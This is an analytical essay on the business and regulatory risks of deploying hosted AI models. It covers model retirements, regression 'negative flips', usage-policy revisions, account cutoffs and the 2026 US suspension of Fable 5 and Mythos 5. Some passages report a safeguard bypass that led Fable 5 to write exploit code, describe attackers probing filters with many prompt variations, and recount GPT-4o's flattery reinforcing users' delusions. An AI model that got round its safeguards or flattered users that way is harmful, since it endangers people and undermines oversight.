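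Support for fine-tuned models differs greatly between suppliers. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than OpenAI. Google Cloud has been extending fine-tuning to newer models, most recently Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Customers of either company will still have to retrain eventually. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, said at an event in October that PayPal had decided to fine-tune less, partly because it had to repeat the work for every new model.

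### How much work a swap takes

Zhang's account comes from *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), which reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In October 2026, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Forty-seven percent said yes. Of these, 70 percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent said it was almost effortless.

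Among respondents whose companies had swapped models, 55 percent said the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45 percent said either that performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model.

These figures are rough. The June round of the same survey had 101 self-selected respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. If October's sample was about as large, about 47 people answered the questions about effort, and sampling error alone would give the 70 percent figure a range of about 57 to 83 percent. People who had a difficult swap may also have been more likely to respond, but the effort figures leave out companies that expected trouble and kept their model.

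VentureBeat didn't ask why companies had swapped models, so its figures mix forced migrations with voluntary upgrades and attempts to save money. A forced migration is probably harder, because the company can't go back to the retired model or wait for a better replacement. With 60 days' notice, a company that needs more than a month of engineering has less than a month left to choose a model and get approval to use it. Google's two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon would be too short even for work that takes "a few weeks".

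Much of the work in a forced migration comes from the software around the model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor an application to the model they start with, and that a newer model may act differently. Kus thinks the choice among the best current models matters less than the code that gives them instructions and controls their tools. If he's right, a migration may go badly even when the replacement is excellent, because the surrounding code was written for the old model.

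### Negative flips

A deployer deciding whether a replacement model is good enough will usually look first at its accuracy, which can hide many new errors. The negative flip rate measures these errors directly, as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) introduced the measure for image classifiers, which have the same problem when their makers update them.

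Suppose the insurer runs both models on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcome it knows. The old model gets 900 right. The new one gets 920 right, but it misses 40 that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 40 divided by 1,000, or 4 percent. The new model also corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. From the two accuracy scores alone, the insurer could have worked out only that the negative flip rate was between zero and 8 percent.

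New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because nobody is looking for them. The insurer's staff may have learned over a year that the agent misreads handwritten invoices, so they check those. Suppose they catch 80 percent of the familiar mistakes but only 20 percent of the new kind. The old model made 100 mistakes, all familiar, and 20 got past them. The new model makes 80 mistakes, 40 familiar and 40 new, and 8 of the familiar ones and 32 of the new ones get through. Twice as many wrong decisions now reach policyholders, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes overall.

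Some flips come from chance rather than the new model. If the old model gets each of 50 close claims right half the time, running it twice would produce about a dozen negative flips. The insurer needs to know this background rate before it blames the new model, and measuring it is part of designing the regression tests.

### Small losses over many steps

Agents make the problem worse because they work in steps. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For tasks with 20 steps, it completes about 82 percent at 99 percent success per step, and about 67 percent at 98 percent. A drop of one percentage point per step, which a test of individual answers could easily miss, nearly doubles the failed tasks, from 18 in 100 to 33.

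The carpet claim needs only three calls to the model, so the same loss would reduce its success rate from 97 to 94 percent. The rate would fall much further for a hospital agent that prepares a patient's discharge by reading notes, comparing prescriptions and booking follow-up appointments, because that work takes many more calls.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers. Real agents sometimes notice an error and try again, which makes them more reliable than the formula implies. A new model may be worse at only one step. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time at reading prescriptions and 99 percent of the time at each of the other 19 steps, its average success rate per step is still 98 percent, but the agent completes only 66 percent of its tasks. That is about the same as if every step had become slightly worse.

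### Evidence that newer versions get things wrong

The most recent evidence comes from developers' complaints in 2026, which are hard to weigh. One complaint on OpenAI's forum was that the newer gpt-realtime-mini worked worse than the snapshot OpenAI withdrew in July for voice agents that speak languages other than English. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer complained that only one old preview model had handled a particular task reliably and that Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated on it 90 percent of the time. The developer cited thousands of logs, but this was one task in one app, and people whose migrations go well seldom write about them.

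In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) studied negative flips more systematically. They found that an update to a language model can make it fail on cases it used to handle, even when its overall performance improves. By training the updated model partly to agree with the old one, they cut negative flips by up to 40 percent between Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. This suggests that providers could reduce negative flips, but a deployer that uses a hosted model usually can't apply the method, which requires access to the weights.

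The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers took the results as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

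Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study had measured a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The first version of the prime test contained only primes. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so the March model scored far higher, though neither was working out the answer. The June model had also started to put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as written even if the code inside was correct.

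The criticism is right about ability, and it matters to anyone judging whether AI is getting worse, but it is less reassuring for a deployer. If the insurer's payment software accepts only a number and the new model outputs "€340 (approved)", the payment fails even though the model assessed the claim correctly.

### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires older models to make room for new ones. To run a model, a provider has to keep its weights in the memory of expensive chips. The chips can process many requests together, which spreads the cost, but a rarely used model takes up the same memory for only a few requests, so each answer costs much more. Google gave a similar reason when it limited access to Gemini 2.5 in September.

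Few people may still be using a model when its provider retires it. In January 2026, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI figures in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. eWeek also notes that every extra model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI argued that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. It gave reliability and easier choice among models as reasons for the 2026 API shutdowns, which one developer in the forum thread dismissed as "simply not a good enough reason".

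Limited computing capacity is a good reason to retire models eventually, but a weaker reason to do so at short notice, since a provider can usually see well in advance that its older models are losing users. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice, and Microsoft sets most retirement dates a year and a half ahead. But an old model uses chips until it is retired, so customers waiting for a newer one may get slower answers or none in the meantime.

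Safety can justify retiring a model faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their replacement models as safer. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose flattery OpenAI had to correct in April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that its training made it especially prone to mirror users' emotions and reinforce their delusions. OpenAI (2026) withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February with two weeks' notice, but kept selling dated snapshots through the API. That makes some sense, because a flattering model is more dangerous to a lonely person than to an insurer processing invoices. The insurer has more reason to worry about forged documents and hidden instructions, and a newer model may well resist those better.

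Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models forces customers to migrate, prevents researchers from continuing studies that compare models over time, and brings some safety risks. It has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make old models available again at some point. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in August 2025 after subscribers protested its retirement. A bank or hospital can't count on a similar reversal, and Microsoft rules out extensions.

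## Changes in usage rules and sudden loss of access

A provider can also change what customers may do with a model it still serves, or stop serving some customers. Deployers may get very little warning of either, whereas a retirement comes with a date.

Most of the rules are public. They include OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and each provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the models for. A change to one of these documents affects a running agent only when the provider applies it through training, the classifiers around the model, or the customer's account, and these work at very different speeds.

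### How a written rule reaches an agent

Training is the slowest way for a rule change to reach an agent, because a revised passage in OpenAI's *Model Spec* affects the agent only once OpenAI has trained a model on it and the agent has moved to that model. When OpenAI published a revision in February 2025, The Verge reported that it didn't immediately change how ChatGPT or OpenAI's other products behaved. A deployer that has pinned a snapshot may not notice a revision until it has to migrate, which could be a year later.

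On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Suppose a policyholder writes "since my policy covers flooding, please pay the €340", but her policy doesn't cover flooding. A model trained on the clarified text might correct her where an older one accepted the false premise. The insurer would see this change only after it next migrated to a new model, and it would struggle to separate this effect from the other differences between the two models.

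A classifier takes time to build, but once the provider switches it on, it applies to the next request, even if the customer has pinned a snapshot. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train the new classifier for Fable 5's return in July 2026. Classifiers also catch innocent requests, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the customer has broken the policy.

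A provider can act against an account immediately. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. A suspension stops everything that runs on the account. If someone in the insurer's marketing department uses the account to send spam, the claims agent could stop too, although nothing was wrong with it. But a provider can hardly promise long notice of a suspension, because that would give a fraudster time to finish the fraud.

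Some rules work in none of these ways. They oblige the deployer to rebuild the agent itself, as Anthropic's latest usage policy does.

### Two revisions of Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic announced one revision of its usage policy on 15 August 2025, and it took effect a month later. The policy already required human oversight and disclosure of AI use in high-risk areas such as law, finance and employment. *Usage policy update* (Anthropic, 2025) explained that these requirements applied only when a model's output reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses.

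The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The person it concerns must also be told that AI produced it. The high-risk areas include medical diagnosis, loans and insurance underwriting.

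A company that uses Claude to assess loan applicants and sells the assessments to banks could argue under the 2025 wording that it was exempt because its customers were businesses. The new version explicitly covers creditworthiness assessments used for loan decisions. If the company's agent used to send scores straight into a bank's approval software, a person now has to review them first, and the applicant has to be told about the AI. A regression test wouldn't detect this change because the model is the same.

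If the insurer's claims decisions also count as high-risk, its agent can no longer pay €340 for a carpet without a human review, whatever permissions the insurer has given it. Reviewing 1,000 claims a week at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or the weekly work of about two full-time employees.

It makes sense to put this burden on deployers, because the company that built the agent can tell which of the model's answers will decide somebody's mortgage, and Anthropic usually can't. ConductAtlas, a service that automatically archives companies' terms, captured the new text on 21 October, so customers had at least 22 days to prepare. Anthropic offers to email them when the policy changes, but three weeks is not long to find and train reviewers.

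The same policy covers agents that control dangerous equipment. If a hospital's agent operates a drug pump, a controller independent of the model must enforce the dose limits. The pump must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic.

Revisions can loosen rules as well. In 2025 Anthropic replaced its ban on all lobbying and campaign content with narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The new rules allowed a charity's agent to draft an honest letter to a member of parliament, but a model trained while the old ban applied might still have tended to refuse. In the same revision Anthropic rewrote its section on law enforcement without changing what it allowed, so a deployer has to read the new text closely to tell whether its agent is affected.

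### Customers cut off as a group

A deployer can follow every rule about use and still lose access because of who owns it or how it connects.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of less than five days' notice and said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Anthropic's position is understandable for a competitor, but Windsurf's customers had no part in the dispute, and their software depended on a supplier they hadn't chosen.

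In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. It argued that the law in those countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that subsidiaries abroad would use Claude to help develop military technology or competing models. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore therefore lost access to Claude because of its parent, regardless of its own conduct. An insurer that sells a majority stake to a Chinese investor would also lose access.

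Anthropic has also acted against software that connects to Claude in ways it doesn't allow. On 9 January 2026 it began to block third-party tools that posed as Claude Code, and many unofficial tools stopped working, according to the small news site AI Hackers. Almost six weeks later, on 18 February, it clarified its terms on how outside agents such as the open-source OpenClaw may connect, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. Anthropic's current usage policy forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the software making them. The company probably has a commercial reason too, since an agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a person who pays the same monthly fee. An institution that pays for the API is much less likely to be cut off this way than one whose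 staff have connected an agent to their personal subscriptions.

### The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5

Many regulated institutions use models under zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it changed these terms by requiring 30 days' storage for Fable 5 and models of similar ability, whichever platform the customer used.

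Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company retains data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that deletes each request immediately is unlikely to detect the pattern. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

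The data retention rule can make a lawful agent unlawful, or at least break the deployer's promises, even though the model's answers stay the same. For example, a hospital that told patients no outside company stores their notes could break that promise by continuing to use the agent. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft began limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the release while its lawyers studied the terms. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that an investigation could expose customers' data or company secrets to a rival.

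Institutions were unlikely to accept the new terms by accident. GitHub (2026) left Fable 5 off for business customers of its coding assistant, Copilot, until an administrator enabled it, which counted as acknowledging the retention rule. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a request to Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock platform fails with an error if the account is set to zero retention. Amazon keeps the stored text in its own systems and doesn't pass it to Anthropic. But if a customer lets Amazon process requests in several regions, the text is stored in the region that handled the request, which may matter to a hospital that must keep its records in one country.

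Customers got Anthropic to soften its data retention rule within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. After talks with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a system that lets an institution keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage and have its own staff review the warnings. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that none of this changes the model's behaviour.

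Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention for internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to change or withdraw this exception, and on Amazon's platforms AWS offers it only until 31 December 2026. A bank that relies on the exception therefore has a deadline that would not appear in a list of model retirements.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

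At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

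The US government directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its customers had received no advance notice, and Anthropic apologised to them in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. This distinction matters little to a European insurer, because the order would have barred nearly all its staff anyway. An American bank whose staff were all citizens lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from everyone else.

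All other Claude models remained available. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day and kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The damage was probably limited, since few institutions can have moved important work to a three-day-old model. An order against a model that banks had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

Customers still had to find every place where their software called the two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to record when access ended and which model took over. It also warned that moving to Opus 4.8 might require a new review because of promises to customers or rules on validating models. So an insurer with a working substitute might not have been free to use it that evening.

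Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Access returned in stages, starting with the most restricted model, Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain "trusted partners" to use it again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which ordinary deployers depended on, remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

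### The dispute over the order

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

The fear behind the order was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws. A reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards would have given that ability to anyone with an account. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The department lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter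 described in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no provider could release a new model. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

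The company ran these tests itself, but they are specific, and they make the reported bypass look like weak grounds for a worldwide ban. They can't rule out that someone would find a worse one. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but it expected that somebody would eventually find one.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. Others suspected that it was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who blamed the company. Girnus argued that if you describe your product as a munition in every press release, a government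 will eventually believe you. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic promoted Mythos, but it doesn't help establish how dangerous the bypass was.

Members of Congress objected to the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

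The legal basis was doubtful too. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its ban covered foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the same bureau advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, isn't an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about AI. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the other model's answers. The essay compares this with ordinary programs, whose source code engineers can partly reconstruct from the version that a computer runs. The rules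 still don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department withdrew its order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the company no longer needed a court to restore its access.

### When the provider opposes the change

Anthropic chose its classifiers, its retention rule and its usage policy, so it could in principle promise a customer not to change them. But the government made the decision to withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic carried it out. Anthropic had resisted requests from the administration to take the model off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

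A promise from the provider can't prevent this. Even if the insurer's contract had guaranteed six months' notice before any withdrawal, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order on 12 June. A contract can at most settle who bears the cost. Anthropic could perhaps have promised to build a system for checking nationality, but that would have preserved access only for American citizens, not for an insurer in Europe.

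Using a second American provider offers only partial protection. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request delayed a new product but didn't take away one that customers were already using. But Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate before a release.

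Keeping an older model ready would have helped more in June. An insurer that still had a tested version of its agent on Opus 4.8 could have switched back that evening and kept paying carpet claims, but only because Anthropic hadn't yet retired that model.

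## Why providers keep the right to change the model

A provider can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model because it owns the model and because no contract with a deployer can cover everything the model might do. Economists studied such arrangements long before language models existed, using coal mines and printing presses as examples. They explained how the customer becomes exposed to the owner's decisions and why the customer may be better off accepting that exposure.

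### What a contract leaves open

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because people try to plan rationally but can't foresee everything. A contract about a language model's behaviour is an extreme case. If household insurance claims differed only in twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the policyholder sent an invoice, there would still be more than a million possible claims, and nobody could write down the right decision for each. The insurer could require the model to decide 95 percent of 1,000 test claims correctly, but that wouldn't specify which 5 percent it could get wrong or how it should decide claims outside the test.

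Someone still has to decide what the contract doesn't settle. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. Likewise, if the insurer's contract promises access to a model but doesn't mention classifiers, the provider decides how strict they are.

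An owner keeps every right that it hasn't given away and that the government hasn't taken away. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took away Anthropic's right to let foreigners use Fable 5.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as a single power, the power to exclude others from using an asset. A company that owns a machine can dismiss one of the people who work on it and keep the rest, while a customer of that company can only stop dealing with the whole firm. An insurer that uses a hosted model is much like that customer. The insurer can't reject a new classifier and keep the old weights, so its only real sanction is to leave the provider.

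### What the insurer risks by building

The insurer can leave easily before it has built anything, because several providers want its business. Once it has written prompts, tests and payment software around one model, much of that work is less useful with any other. Williamson calls such assets specific, and observes that they replace competition among many bidders with two parties who depend on each other. Some of this dependence develops later, as staff learn by doing.

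In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates the danger with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract doesn't say how much ash the coal may contain. Years later the mine supplies coal with a lot of ash, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demands a high price for anything cleaner. The plant has to pay, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost even more. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

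The insurer could face the same problem with its claims agent. Suppose the agent costs €100,000 to build and yields €180,000 over its lifetime, and the provider charges €20,000 for the model over that time. The insurer earns €60,000. With a rival provider's model, the agent would yield only €150,000 at the same price, and moving it would cost €40,000.

Once the insurer has spent the 100, it can't get the money back, so it compares only what it would earn from then on. Staying yields 180 minus the price, and switching yields 150 − 20 − 40 = 90. The insurer stays unless the price exceeds 90, so the provider can raise it from 20 to 90. The provider could also keep the price at 20 and let the service get worse until the agent yields only 110. Either way, the insurer loses 10 on the project as a whole. An insurer that foresees this doesn't build the agent, and both companies miss out on a profitable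 project.

| | Switching costs 40 | Switching costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer keeps if it switches | 90 | 120 |
| Highest price at which it stays | 90 | 60 |
| Most the provider can take beyond the original 20 | 70 | 40 |
| Result of the whole project in that case | −10 | 20 |

In general, the provider can take (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + *s*, where *v*₁ is what the agent yields on the provider's model, *v*₂ is what it yields on the alternative, and *s* is the switching cost. Only *s* comes from the insurer's dependence. The other 30, *v*₁ − *v*₂, comes from the provider's model being better, which the provider could have charged for from the start.

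The loss of 10 is the worst case. If the two companies bargained and split the 70 evenly, the insurer would earn 25. It should build the agent unless it expects the provider to take more than 60.

A vendor that builds the agent for the insurer may be in a weaker position, because it depends on two other companies. Hart and Moore describe a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one rich customer wants and that he can cook only on a particular yacht. The meals would be worth 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with the skipper and the customer. He would get 80, less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the 240 only with the customer and gets 120, which is enough to make learning worthwhile. A vendor whose software suits one insurer and runs on one provider's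 model is in a similar position to the chef when the skipper owns the yacht.

### Where the example fits AI badly

The example assumes that the provider can raise the price freely after the insurer has built, and that the rival's offer never improves. In practice, rival offers have improved very quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. If the rival in the example cut its price from 20 to 5, the provider could take 55 instead of 70, and the insurer would come out 5 ahead even in the worst case.

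Cheaper rivals don't help the insurer much if its problem is a change in the model's behaviour. Most of the changes in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 weren't attempts to extract money. Claude Code's memory loss, for example, came from a bug. The hold-up example leaves out this sort of harm, in which the customer loses and the provider gains nothing. Suppose an update meant to help everybody reduces the claims agent's yield from 180 to 120. The insurer keeps 100 if it stays and 90 if it switches, so it stays and loses 60.

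Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate without cost once they see what the contract left out, so they always reach an efficient arrangement. That is plausible for a printer and a publisher, but a provider can't renegotiate each update with many thousands of customers. Williamson's version of the theory fits better because he focuses more on partners who fail to adapt to each other after something unexpected happens. He reports that economists had tested predictions from his approach more than 800 times by 2006 and broadly confirmed them, though in other industries.

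Reputation also restrains providers. A company that takes advantage of its first customers will find it harder to win new ones, and this matters most in a growing market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits from a high estimate, but even half that growth would give providers good reason to protect their reputations.

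That restraint may be weakening. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) found that American businesses' AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October 2026, based on data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. At that monthly rate, spending would grow by about 22 percent a year. As growth slows, a provider depends more on existing customers for future revenue and is more tempted to raise their prices.

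Competition can also protect the deployer before it signs. A provider that expects to profit from dependent customers later has a reason to offer them good terms now. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a two-period economic model in which a deployer gets better at adapting a provider's AI model by using it, and a rival arrives in the second period. If the deployer learns little, the provider charges a high fee at once and lets the deployer leave. If learning matters more, the provider still charges a high fee but discloses less, so that its published tools don't make the rival's AI model easier to adopt. If learning matters a great deal, the provider charges a low fee at first, because the experience the deployer gains will keep it with the provider.

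In the insurer's case, an initial discount of 15 would turn the worst-case loss of 10 into a gain of 5. Xu and colleagues also find that the provider has more trouble keeping a deployer that can reuse its experience elsewhere, and they advise deployers to assess how much of that experience would carry over.

A provider's incentives change if it also competes with its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that sells API access to application developers while offering its own application, and focuses on ways the provider could disadvantage those developers other than through price. Windsurf came close to this situation in June 2025, when Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, cut most of Windsurf's Claude capacity. An insurer faces less risk because the large model providers don't sell household insurance, but the vendor of its claims software might one day compete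 with the provider that supplies its model.

### How often deployers switch

Deployers increasingly try several models but mostly rely on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 percent of their traffic to a single model. The share using several models also overstates how many firms had a second provider ready. The firm-level data come from Microsoft's cloud, where nearly all the widely used models were OpenAI's at the time, so a firm with two models usually still had one provider.

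Leadership changes much faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. During 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share there at some point, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably a poor guide to how fast a bank would switch. Even there, a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took traffic from older Sonnets, which means many of these customers were changing models without changing providers.

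Customers may stay with a provider because they prefer its models. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost roughly 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the traffic in December 2025. OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so switching costs can't explain much of that. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy and support. In the insurer's example, this preference corresponds to the 30 it would lose by using a less suitable model, not the 40 it would spend on moving.

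Ramp's summer figures, reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), are more recent and point to a shift from Anthropic towards OpenAI among American companies. New customers can cause such a shift even if nobody leaves, so it is only weak evidence that switching is easy. VentureBeat's October survey is better evidence of how hard switching is, because most of the engineers in it needed weeks to swap a model.

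Buyers may be able to avoid some of that cost. Williamson points out that a buyer can design a product to be less specific to one supplier if it accepts somewhat worse performance, and the owner of Hart's power plant could get similar protection by building it halfway between several mines. The software equivalent is a routing layer that translates an agent's requests for different providers. *The Inference Bottleneck* predicts that such layers will reduce switching costs over time, but less so for products built around one model's particular features.

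### State that stays with the provider

An agent that works on something for days builds up state, which includes the conversation so far, the results from its tools and the model's reasoning. In the carpet claim, the insurer's software stored the conversation and sent it with every call, so it could have sent the conversation to another provider instead. OpenAI's API can also store the conversation, in which case the customer's software only refers to the previous response.

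Customers who decline this still can't read everything they receive. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, explains that OpenAI returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form and can compress long conversations into another encrypted item. The customer can save these items and send them back to OpenAI, but can't inspect them or convert them for another company's model. Anthropic and Google encrypt reasoning too. Mozilla.ai develops open-source software for managing models, so it has an interest in making lock-in look alarming.

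Moving the carpet claim to a new model would lose almost nothing, because the insurer can hand over the visible conversation as plain text. An agent that has spent a week investigating a suspected fraud could lose more, because a summary would preserve its conclusions but the new model would have to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. Memory that the provider keeps between sessions is even harder to move, since the deployer may be unable to export particular facts from it, or easily correct or delete them.

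Grossman and Hart use insurance to show why ownership of records matters. For them, the important difference between an independent insurance agent and an employed one is that the independent agent owns the list of clients. An insurer that lets a provider keep the memory of the insurer's software agent has given up something like the client list. A contract can state that the data belong to the insurer, but that is of little use if only the provider's models can read them.

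Deployers get better performance in return. According to the Mozilla.ai post, when OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and compressed its context, the model's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Encryption probably also protects the provider from rivals that would train their own models on the reasoning. The post recommends treating the provider's stored state as a disposable aid and keeping the authoritative record elsewhere. For the insurer, that would mean saving each document, tool result and decision in its own database.

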